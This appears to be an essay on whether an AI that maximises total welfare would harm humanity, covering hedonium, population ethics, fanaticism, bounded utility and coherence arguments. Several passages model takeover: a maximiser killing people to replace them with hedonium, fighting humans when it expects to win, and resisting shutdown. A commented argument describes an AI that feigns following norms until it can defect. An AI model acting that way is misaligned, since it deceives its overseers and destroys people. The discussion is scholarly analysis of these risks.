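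An AI that maximised human pleasure would plug everyone into Nozick's experience machine without asking, since this raises the total whatever they would have chosen. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most people say they would choose real life. But when researchers asked people to assume they were already in the machine, and that life outside would be different or worse, most preferred to stay. Part of the resistance may therefore be attachment to the life people already have, although Caviola and Greene still take the findings to suggest that people value things other than pleasure, such as authenticity. A sum of pleasure leaves out both attachment and authenticity, so the maximiser would plug people in whichever explanation is right.

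Nozick's other famous case, from *Constraints and Animals* in the same 1974 book, is that of "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximising total welfare then seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster. Hedonium plays the same role in the table above, where it gains 50 units of welfare for every unit that people lose.

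A utilitarian might answer that nobody can really imagine one being whose gains outweigh the losses of billions of people, so our reactions to the story are worthless. That answer is weaker if such beings could exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses ways they might, and calls them "super-beneficiaries", beings with a superhuman efficiency at deriving well-being from resources.

Chappell gives a better answer in *Negative Utility Monsters*. He imagines a monster that starts out in more agony than everyone else put together could ever feel, and suggests that it may no longer seem absurd for others to give up a great deal to relieve it. This weakens Nozick's case as a general objection to adding up welfare. It is a weaker reply to the hedonium case, because hedonium does not exist yet and so is not suffering.

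### The benevolent world-exploder

If the problem is producing ever more pleasure, a natural remedy is to aim only at reducing suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", a view now called negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering and would be the ruler's duty on Popper's principle.

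Popper also had principles against tyranny and in favour of tolerance, which the ruler would presumably violate. Smart thought these principles mattered because tyranny causes misery in the long run, and a ruler who destroys the world leaves nobody to suffer it. Ordinary utilitarianism seemed better to him because it can count the happiness the victims would have enjoyed.

That defence works only if nothing happier takes the victims' place. In the table, destroying humanity loses 1,000 units of happiness and replacing it with hedonium gains 50,000. Knutsson (2017) presents two cases of this kind against traditional utilitarianism. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total well-being will be slightly greater. "Suboptimal Paradise" is the same except that the victims live in a world with no suffering. Traditional utilitarianism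 implies that the killing is right in both cases. Nozick had earlier asked whether one may kill a person and immediately substitute another who will be just as happy.

Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, thinks the traditional version is worse on this point. He considers killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder, among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and much easier to justify than killing to make room for extra happiness. Even readers who disagree can accept his more modest conclusion that philosophers cannot reject negative utilitarianism for endorsing the end of the world and then recommend the traditional version as safe. He adds that an AI with roughly traditional utilitarian values might kill people for the same reasons as a paperclip maximiser.

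### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians would welcome the replacement of humans. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot" and thinks that humans should step aside for beings who could live far better lives. Tännsjö may mean a slow and peaceful succession, and Knutsson doesn't know of anywhere he defends killing everyone. But a utilitarian who thinks the result is good enough, yet opposes killing everyone to reach it, has to explain why the killing would outweigh everything gained.

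The best argument for accepting the conclusion is that our feelings about such cases are unreliable. Caviola and Greene point out that saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving 10, so there is little reason to trust our feelings about a choice between 1,000 units of welfare and 50,000. Feelings also respond to details that seem morally irrelevant. In one study, 59% of people approved of stopping a runaway trolley with a man's body to save five others when a switch dropped him through a trapdoor, but only 31% approved when someone had to push him by hand. The people now judging hedonium are also the ones it would replace, so they are not impartial.

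Caviola and Greene claim that psychology can cast doubt on certain intuitive arguments against utilitarianism but cannot show that the theory is correct. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust a vague horror at a strange future. It seems to do less damage to the belief that killing people who want to live wrongs them, because that belief does not depend on being able to picture large numbers. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the parallel with the paperclip maximiser and disputes only whether the outcome is bad. People who think it is bad would have the same reason to fear either machine.

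### Happy lives and satisfied preferences

Other utilitarians reject hedonium because they never thought pleasure was valuable in isolation. At present only creatures with lives of their own can feel pleasure, so we increase it by making those lives better. Technology could make it possible to produce pleasure without such lives, and the most efficient way might be to repeat a single delightful second for ever in a mind with no past, plans or company. A utilitarian who wants happy lives can say that a universe full of such seconds would be nearly worthless.

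This makes the ideal future far more attractive, but it does not save people alive now. Suppose that rich simulated lives, with friendships and projects, yield 10 units of welfare for each unit of resources, while existing humans still yield only 1. The maximum is then 10,000 units, all of it in lives that many people would be glad to have. The measure would protect existing humans only if it ranked ordinary human lives as the best possible use of matter. Carlsmith observes that whichever ideal pattern one chooses, squishy human bodies will be an inefficient way of producing it.

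Preference utilitarianism looks more promising. It judges outcomes by how far people get what they want, or would want after careful reflection, and nearly everyone wants to stay alive. It also seems less domineering, since the agent serves everyone else's ideals rather than imposing its own. Carlsmith finds the view attractive but thinks its pure form fails in the cases of possible people, paperclippers and especially sadists.

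Possible people pose a problem because an agent that can create new beings can also choose what they will want. It could make immense numbers of tiny minds that each want a single switch to be on, then turn on all the switches. If this satisfied 50 units of preference for every unit that humans could, the table would apply unchanged. The agent could ignore the preferences of anyone who does not exist yet, but then it would have no direct reason to care whether future generations live well. Counting the wishes of every being who might exist would not work either, because for each possible wish there is a possible being who wants the opposite.

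An altruist who maximises the satisfaction of preferences might have to turn Earth over to paperclip production if distant star systems held enough paperclippers, even if the paperclippers would never learn of it. Sadists make the problem worse. If enough of them wanted there to be suffering in a patch of desert they would never see, their combined preference would outweigh the victim's wish not to suffer. The altruist could disregard sadistic preferences, but would then need some standard other than preference for deciding which ones count. Carlsmith concludes only that the preferences of others cannot be the whole of ethics, not that they have no weight in themselves.

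### Following rules instead of calculating

Many utilitarians would say that anyone who concludes from the theory that they should kill everybody has misunderstood how to apply it. A naive utilitarian estimates the total welfare each act would produce and performs the act with the highest estimate. Knutsson describes the usual alternative, indirect act-utilitarianism. On this view, the right act is still the one that produces the greatest total, but people generally get closer to that standard by following moral rules and developing a good character than by estimating totals.

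This is a strong reply for human beings. Our estimates are often wrong, and they tend to err in our own favour. Other people can also sense when someone would betray them for a good enough reason, and they avoid dealing with that person. A utilitarian who would never consider murder will therefore probably do more good than one who would.

Knutsson doubts that the reply works when the whole world is at stake. The theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it produced the greatest total, even if a good utilitarian would never do it. The best dispositions may also vary between people, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to act if the stakes were high enough. If a utilitarian should ever set the rules aside and calculate, it is in these cases.

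Some non-utilitarian theories have a related weakness. Threshold deontology forbids certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, unless enough is at stake. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the amount of hedonium at stake could soon exceed any threshold. A high threshold might still stop a machine from killing people for their atoms, which are worth little on a cosmic scale. It would be less likely to stop a machine that expected those people to switch it off before it could convert a galaxy into hedonium.

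The argument from human error is also much weaker when the agent calculates better than we do. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky endorses the title's rule for humans, who run on "corrupted hardware", but not for a society of AIs with well-calibrated estimates. He would not insist that a well-designed friendly AI must refuse to push one person off a ledge to stop a train. The argument from trust remains, but it depends on the agent needing other people.

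### When the agent no longer needs cooperation

The figures in the table show how much protection this need provides. Suppose people can fight the machine and have a probability q of winning. If they win, they keep all the resources and total welfare is 1,000. If they lose, it is 50,000. Alternatively, the machine can offer them 1% of the resources for a reliable peace, for a total of 49,510. The expected total from fighting is

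50,000 − 49,000q

which is lower than 49,510 whenever q is above 0.01. The machine therefore prefers to make peace if people have more than a 1% chance of winning, and prefers to fight if they have less. The same calculation works for other offers. With one chance in a thousand, people can hold on to a thousandth of the resources. Their share shrinks along with their power, and when they have no chance at all they get nothing.

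No real machine could be certain of victory. On these figures, a risk of defeat of just over one in twenty billion would be enough to make it spare the Milky Way, if sparing the galaxy removed the risk. But survivors might be a danger, for instance by building a rival machine. If leaving people alive made defeat more likely, the same caution would be a reason to kill them.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the practical benefits of tolerance and cooperation often depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. But he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss those benefits, since humans and machines may still be roughly matched at crucial stages on the way to a world with far more capable AI. Knutsson finds it plausible that developing such AI carefully and peacefully would be best by utilitarian standards, because a failed attempt to seize control could lose an enormous amount of welfare.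 Both points give a utilitarian machine reasons to cooperate while it is weak, but they protect people later only if the machine keeps agreements that no longer benefit it.

There is an argument that a maximising machine would keep its promises even after gaining power. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can read faces finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will drive him to town only if he will really pay once they arrive. Paying gains the traveller nothing once he is in town, but only a traveller who would pay gets there. Similarly, people might hand power only to a machine that would keep its promises afterwards, so a machine seeking power would benefit from being one that does.

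This works only if people can judge an AI's intentions as well as the driver judges the traveller's. They may not be able to, argues Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. An agent that cares only about the distant future can maintain a reputation for following norms while this is useful, then stop once it can get away with it. Few humans are patient enough to pretend for years, but an AI might be. It could also make copies of itself instead of winning allies. Carl Shulman replies that two AIs could enforce a bargain by jointly building a third to carry it out and transferring their resources to it in small instalments. That might prevent conflict between the AIs, but people would benefit only if they could check the third AI's design or if one of the other two bargained on their behalf.

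One reason for restraint would apply even if humanity had no power. Knutsson describes the argument, which assumes that the universe is probably very large and contains many agents who reason alike. If a machine kills everyone it can, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere, some with quite different goals, will also do things it disapproves of. If enough of them face choices with high enough stakes, sparing people could have greater expected value than killing them. But the argument requires a disputed decision theory, in which an agent weighs what its choice indicates about others as well as what the choice causes. It also requires enough similar agents for this consideration to outweigh the immediate gain.

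Byrnes thinks it is possible to build a highly capable AI that cares about respecting norms as well as about the distant future, and he gives humans as an example. Such an agent could leave people their 1% and accept the loss of 490 units, even if nobody could punish it for taking that share. But maximising total welfare would then no longer be its only goal.

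## Can a better measure of welfare remove the bad results?

If maximising the sum of everyone's welfare leads to results that most people reject, perhaps the machine should maximise a better measure of how well a population is doing. Philosophers have looked for one since the 1980s, but the best-known alternatives avoid one bad implication only by accepting another. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no measure can meet a short list of modest conditions. Even a machine that maximises the expected value of a perfect measure may risk the whole world to increase it.

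### More people or happier people

In 1984 Parfit pointed out that, according to total utilitarianism, however happy a population is, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, because its total welfare would be greater. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100 have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion. A machine that maximised total welfare would choose the larger population if these were its only options, although it would rank hedonium above both.

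Two other measures avoid this result. The average view ranks populations by welfare per person. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and adds up the results, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. The table uses a critical level of 10 and gives the total and critical-level scores in billions.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level score |
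|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 trillion people at 1 | 2,000 | 1 | −18,000 |
| 10 billion at 100, plus 2 trillion at 1 | 3,000 | 1.5 | −17,100 |
| 10 billion at 100, plus 1 billion at −100 | 900 | 81.8 | 790 |

Both alternatives rank the happy 10 billion above the 2 trillion. But the last two rows show that, on either view, it is better to add a billion people in torment to a happy world than to add 2 trillion people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. On the average view, it follows because the 2 trillion are so numerous that they lower the average further. On the critical-level view, each of their lives counts as a loss of 9, which adds up to a greater total loss than the billion lives in torment.

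The average view has other odd results. It implies that one person with a welfare of 101 is better than 10 billion people at 100, so a machine designing a population from nothing might create a single blissful mind. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) repeats an older objection, that on this view the case for having a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A child with a welfare of 60 would improve the world if everyone else who ever lived averaged 50, but would make it worse if they averaged 70.

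The critical level mostly raises the welfare at which the Repugnant Conclusion arises. With a level of 10, a trillion people at 11 score 1,000 billion, which beats the 900 billion of the happy population. With a higher level, the lives in that enormous population are better, but more lives worth living count as losses.

### Four conditions that conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes theorems by Arrhenius that apply to every possible measure of this kind. The simplest has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

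1. **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make a population worse.
3. **Inequality Aversion.** Take a well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the middle level.
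4. **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in a perfectly equal one is better off than everyone in the other, the equal one is better.

To see the conflict, suppose that 10 billion people at welfare level 100 are the kind of population the Quality condition requires, and compare them with three other populations.

| | Population |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
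| B | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 990 billion others at 1 |
| C | 1 trillion people at 2 |
| D | 1 trillion people at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by Dominance Addition, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B by Inequality Aversion. (B and C have equal totals. Anyone who thinks this step needs more people at the bottom can add them, since the condition requires only that some number is enough.) D is better than C by Egalitarian Dominance. Together, these steps imply that D is better than A. But everyone in D has very low welfare, so A is at least as good as D by the Quality condition, which is a contradiction.

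Any score that gives each population a single number ranks all four consistently, so it must break at least one condition. Total utilitarianism breaks Quality, because D's total is three times A's. The average and critical-level views break Dominance Addition, because the 990 billion added people lower the score. An earlier theorem by Arrhenius similarly shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications, including the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions.

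### Goals that leave some outcomes unranked

Eckersley concludes that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. He applies this to software that allocates doctors' time or assesses defendants in criminal cases, to autonomous weapons, and to more powerful future systems.

Eckersley considers and rejects several ways to keep the strict function. The system could learn its ranking from human feedback, but people have the conflicting intuitions that produce the theorems, and any complete ranking it learned would still have to violate some of those intuitions. Designers could combine several measures, but the weighting between them fails when populations grow. Suppose the score is the average plus one ten-billionth of the total, so that the two count equally for a population of 10 billion. The happy 10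 billion then score 100 + 100 = 200, and the 2 trillion score 1 + 200 = 201, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Designers could also accept one of the unwelcome implications, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus.

Eckersley proposes two ways to make the objective uncertain. One is a partial order, in which the agent ranks some pairs of outcomes and treats others as incomparable. He proves that the agent must then treat at least two pairs in a cycle like the one above as incomparable. If only A and B were incomparable, the other three conditions would still make A at least as good as D, D better than C, and C at least as good as B. A would therefore be better than B, which Dominance Addition forbids.

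The agent could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings, for instance by being 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley shows more generally that, for a cycle of n steps, at least one of these probabilities must be 1/n or more.

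An agent that cannot rank its options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the unranked options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie. He admits that none is ideal. If a system does nothing because it cannot choose between two patients, both may die. Asking a person works only if someone is available, and that person has the same conflicting intuitions.

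For an agent that assigns probabilities, he suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. This rule gives definite instructions but ignores how much is at stake. The agent could take an option that is 80% likely to be slightly better than the others and 20% likely to be monstrous.

It may therefore be better to accept an imperfect total. Britain's National Health Service compares treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for the quality of those years. Eckersley points out that the impossibility theorems apply to this measure too. But a health service that refused to compare treatments until philosophers had resolved the paradoxes would help fewer patients, and few of its decisions involve a choice between billions of happy people and trillions of barely happy ones. Eckersley replies that small decisions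 can also violate principles people care about, and that chains of them can do harm in proportion to the power of whoever makes them. That seems right, and it suggests that the danger of relying on a flawed total depends on how much power the decision-maker has. Such a total is a tolerable guide for a hospital that can alter little and whose staff can overrule it, but it is much more dangerous in an agent that can choose the size and nature of the whole population, because that agent can bring about the cases where the measure goes wrong.

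Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives would do so only if the others threatened a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. Uncertainty alone may not remove the reasons for seeking power, because an agent that is unsure which of many rankings is correct might still see that more resources would help it under nearly all of them.

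### Betting the whole world

Suppose someone solves these problems and finds a measure of value that everyone accepts. A machine that maximises expected value by this measure can take a bet that doubles all the value in the world with probability 0.51 and otherwise destroys everything. The expected value after the bet is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the value before it, so the machine takes the bet. If it wins, it faces the same choice again and bets for the same reason.

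| Rounds | Value if every bet wins | Chance that anything survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After 100 rounds the expected value is about 7.2 times what the machine started with, and the chance that anything is left is about 6 in 10³⁰. All of the expected value comes from that one astronomically good outcome. By its own standard, the machine would never do better to stop. The paperclip maximiser's utility is linear in paperclips, so it would accept the same bets with paperclips as the stake.

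Maximising expected value works well in the long run for someone who makes many independent bets. The wins make up for the losses, so they will almost certainly end up with about the expected amount per bet. This common defence of maximising expected value fails here because every round stakes everything, and one loss leaves nothing to bet. Wilkinson suggests that the long-run argument can still apply to moral choices because countless people make separate decisions, and some of their long shots will succeed. This is reasonable when each decision affects a small part of the world, but it doesn't help when one agent bets all of it.

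### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Large enough prizes can also make a maximiser accept bets that it is almost certain to lose. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something far better. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, giving up the wallet gains him 1,000 happy days in expectation, so he hands it over.

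Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. This works if his trust falls at least as fast as the promises grow, but the mugger can quickly name a vastly larger number, and it isn't obvious that the probability must always shrink to match. Another reply is that people who pay muggers attract more of them. In the online discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one contributor suspects that a maximiser that better understood such strategic situations could refuse to pay, but has no definite proposal. For moral decisions, the same contributor accepts Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward justifies religious belief. That wager doesn't involve a mugger, and a machine could also find unlikely but enormous rewards without anyone offering them.

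In an example from Wilkinson that involves no mugger, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one person, or to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value must fund the research, even if the donation has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference.

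Wilkinson defends this verdict as part of a general claim he calls Fanaticism. According to Fanaticism, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that having that chance of winning it, and otherwise getting nothing, is better than the certain gain. He agrees that this sounds absurd, but argues that denying it is worse.

One of Wilkinson's arguments, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. Saving one life for certain seems worse than a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. That seems worse than a very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent can deny that every step is an improvement,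 and may not find this hard to accept.

He also argues that increasing all the prizes in two gambles by the same proportion should not change how the gambles rank. Anyone who accepts this principle but rejects Fanaticism must accept a sharp break somewhere on the scale of probabilities. An astronomical gain with a probability just below the break would be no better than a trivial gain with a very slightly higher probability.

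Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns past welfare, which nobody can now affect. Total utilitarians count all the welfare there has ever been, including that of the Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. An opponent of Fanaticism might prefer saving one life to a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize. If this person is uncertain in the right way about past welfare, adding it to both options can make the gamble at least as likely as the safe choice to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It would then be very hard to deny that the gamble is better, yet the person knows they would prefer the safe choice whatever they learned from years of research into the Indus Valley.

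This result requires extreme uncertainty. In Wilkinson's example, the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. Expected value therefore cannot rank the two options either. To produce these odds, the curve's spread would have to be equivalent to at least a billion lives. Wilkinson replies that a rational person should give some credence to such distributions, and that even a little is enough to produce the problem.

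*On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) sides with the opponents of fanaticism. Wilkinson accepts that the step-by-step argument is an obvious one for opponents to reject. They can also deny that only the proportions between prizes matter. It does not seem irrational to take a risk with ten lives that one would refuse to take with all of humanity. Wilkinson answers that, if every life adds the same value, the last one should count as much as the first. But two people could agree about the value of every life and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

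Intuition is the other source of resistance to Fanaticism. Wilkinson distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly, and cites a study in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* responds that his objections to Fanaticism grow stronger the more he reflects on it, so they are not just initial reactions.

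The St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, also poses a problem for fanaticism. A coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. An agent that maximised expected lives saved would give up any finite number of lives to play, and would then give up whatever it won to play again.

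In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rational agents may differ in how much weight they give to tiny chances of enormous outcomes, but that the most comprehensive forms of both Fanaticism and its denial are irrational.

An agent that is unsure whether Fanaticism is true may still act like a fanatic. The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that this would happen even if the agent gave Fanaticism only one chance in ten billion of being true, because a fanatical theory can assign stakes large enough to outweigh the doubt. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, likewise finds that agents who average over moral theories, weighting each by its probability, face the problem of fanaticism too. If an agent with uncertain objectives, as Eckersley proposes, resolved its doubts by averaging, it would again be maximising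 a single score. His rule of choosing the option most likely to be best avoids this, but only because it ignores the size of the stakes.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Many economists deal with these gambles by giving utility an upper limit. The agent still prefers more value to less, but each further unit adds less utility. For example, let v be the value of the world as a multiple of its value today, and let utility be v / (v + 1). An empty world then has a utility of 0, today's world has 0.5, a world twice as good has 0.67, and the upper limit is 1.

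This agent refuses the bet that doubles or destroys everything, because the bet's expected utility is 0.51 × 0.67, or 0.34, which is less than the 0.5 it already has. It would need a better than 75% chance of winning to accept, and after one win it would need more than 83% to bet again. The mugger can't promise to add more than 0.5 to the agent's utility, so if the agent trusts him little enough, he can't persuade it by naming a larger number.

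The protection depends on where utility begins to level off. Suppose the formula is v / (v + 1,000,000), so that utility reaches half its maximum only when the world is a million times as valuable as today's. For small values this is almost a straight line, and the agent accepts the 51% bet fifteen times in a row before the curve flattens enough for it to refuse. The chance that anything survives all fifteen bets is about 1 in 24,000. The theory of rational choice doesn't specify which formula a designer should use.

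A lower ceiling makes the agent too cautious once things are going well. Under the original formula, a world 1,000 times as good as ours has a utility of about 0.999001. The agent would refuse to exchange that world for a 99.9% chance of a better one, however much better, if the remaining 0.1% meant losing everything. This caution is harder to defend if value increases with every happy life, as total utilitarians believe, though some people may find it prudent.

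A ceiling also makes choices depend on events that they cannot affect, which is Wilkinson's main complaint about it. Suppose an agent with the original formula can add 1 unit of value for certain or take a 60% chance of adding 2. If there is no other value in the universe, the certain gain has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent should take the certain gain. If ancient Egypt and distant galaxies already contain 10 units, the certain gain comes to 0.9167 and the gamble to 0.9175, so the agent should gamble. The agent would therefore need to estimate how much value exists in distant times and places to decide how much risk to take today.

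Finally, a ceiling changes which gambles the agent takes but not which outcome it prefers. The machine in the earlier example could fight humanity for all its resources or leave people 1% of them in return for peace. When it maximised total welfare, it preferred peace only if people had more than a 1% chance of winning. If today's world is set at 1, victory is worth 50 and peace 49.51. The original formula gives these almost the same utility, so the machine has little to gain by fighting and much to lose. It now prefers peace if people have more than about a 0.04% chance of winning. But if it were certain to win, it would still take everything, because 50 is better than 49.51 under any formula in which more value means more utility.

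## Must a capable agent maximise a utility function?

An agent with a ceiling on its utility is still a maximiser. Designers could try to avoid maximisation by building an agent without a utility function, but many writers on AI safety have doubted that a highly capable agent could lack one. They rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent without a utility function will end up worse off by its own standards.

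### The money pump

In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university in 1955 offers someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank lowers the salary by only $500. But they prefer assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference in pay matters more to them than the higher rank, so their preferences form a cycle.

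The candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate wanted every swap, but now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could avoid being exploited by thinking ahead. They would be sure to accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave them a full professor with less money. They would rather be an assistant professor, so they would stop after one swap. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that the exploiter asks for money at the start. The candidate now knows all three offers in advance, and once they accept one, no more follow.

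| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full professorship, minus $20 | Associate professorship | Accept |
| Second | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship | Accept |
| Third | Assistant professorship | Full professorship | Accept |

The candidate reasons from the bottom row upwards. They would take the third offer, so declining the second would lead to the assistant professorship. They prefer the associate professorship, so they would take the second offer. Declining the first would therefore lead to the associate professorship, and they would rather pay $20 to stay a full professor. So they pay for a contract that they could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

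No utility function fits circular preferences, because each option would need a higher utility than the one before it, all the way round the circle. Gustafsson also argues that money pumps work against agents that violate completeness or independence, two of the other conditions in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and that something close to a money pump works against agents that violate continuity. An agent that meets all the conditions acts as an expected-utility maximiser.

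The argument about AI adds a prediction that very capable agents will stop wasting resources, either because they notice the waste and change their behaviour, or because training penalises sure losses and so eliminates the agents that suffer them. Tarsney describes the second route in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but is sceptical of it. If either prediction is right, advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers, and the paperclip maximiser is a simplified picture of all of them.

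### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this conclusion is nearly empty. Take any agent and list what it does in every situation. Then define a utility function that gives a point whenever the agent does what is on the list:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns a point at every step and any other behaviour would earn less, so the agent maximises this function. The same is true of a robot that only twitches, and even of the candidate who paid three bribes, if the utility function ranks a history with three bribes highest. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals.

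The construction works because the function ranks whole histories, including the agent's own actions. A function that ranks only states of the world at a particular time is much more restrictive. If the candidate cares only about the contract and the money they end up with, and more money is better, no function of states can explain the three bribes. The paperclip story needs a simple function of states, such as the number of paperclips in the far future. An agent with that goal has a use for almost any matter and energy it can get, unlike an agent that earns its points by twitching on schedule.

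The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent's utility to be defined over states of the world rather than histories. People often care about histories, for instance when they want to win a game without cheating, and nobody thinks this makes them incoherent. Shah also asks readers to imagine a world that an AI could predict perfectly. The theorem's conditions about gambles would be irrelevant there, and it would require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. A paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous in that world, so the danger must come from what it ranks highest.

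Some people excuse a wasteful choice by describing its outcome more finely. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. On his view, nobody can rationally care whether they are a full professor who is $20 poorer or a full professor who is $20 poorer and could have kept the money. With this answer, the money pump still works as an argument about rationality. The answer is less useful for predicting what machines will do, because a machine could care about such differences whether or not that is rational.

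The argument may still have some predictive value. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the claim in its title, using "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The candidate's case shows how this force might work. They care about pay and rank, so once they see where the bribes lead, they have a reason to make their preferences consistent, which the twitching robot lacks. Such a force would make an agent that already cares about outcomes more consistent, but would not give goals to an agent that had none.

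Shah himself expects advanced AI to be goal-directed by default, because such systems are economically useful. But in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* he points out that this depends on what people decide to build. They might instead build an assistant that interprets requests with common sense, or a collection of services that each work on a task for an hour and then stop. One commenter objected that competition may push designers back towards goal-directed agents, because they provide economic efficiency "for free". Shah answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and hoped that the people building AI could be convinced of the danger.

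### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also lack a utility function because its preferences are incomplete, as with the partial orders that Eckersley recommended. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. This person can't value pistachio and mint exactly equally, because then they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

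These preferences seem to leave an agent open to a money pump. An agent that has mint with chips may swap it for pistachio, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap the pistachio for plain mint for the same reason, which means it has lost the chips and gained nothing.

An agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then refuses the plain mint because it remembers giving up mint with chips. Thornley recommends a more general policy called resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that swapped only for something strictly better would miss some free improvements. With a bowl of plain mint, it would refuse pistachio even if it knew that it would next be offered mint with chips in return for the pistachio.

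Gustafsson thinks resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan, is irrational. He argues that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so options it has already given up are irrelevant. Thornley replies that engineers need not settle this, because a machine that sticks to its plans is clearly possible. Such a machine can keep its incomplete preferences without losing anything to an exploiter, so it has no reason to complete them.

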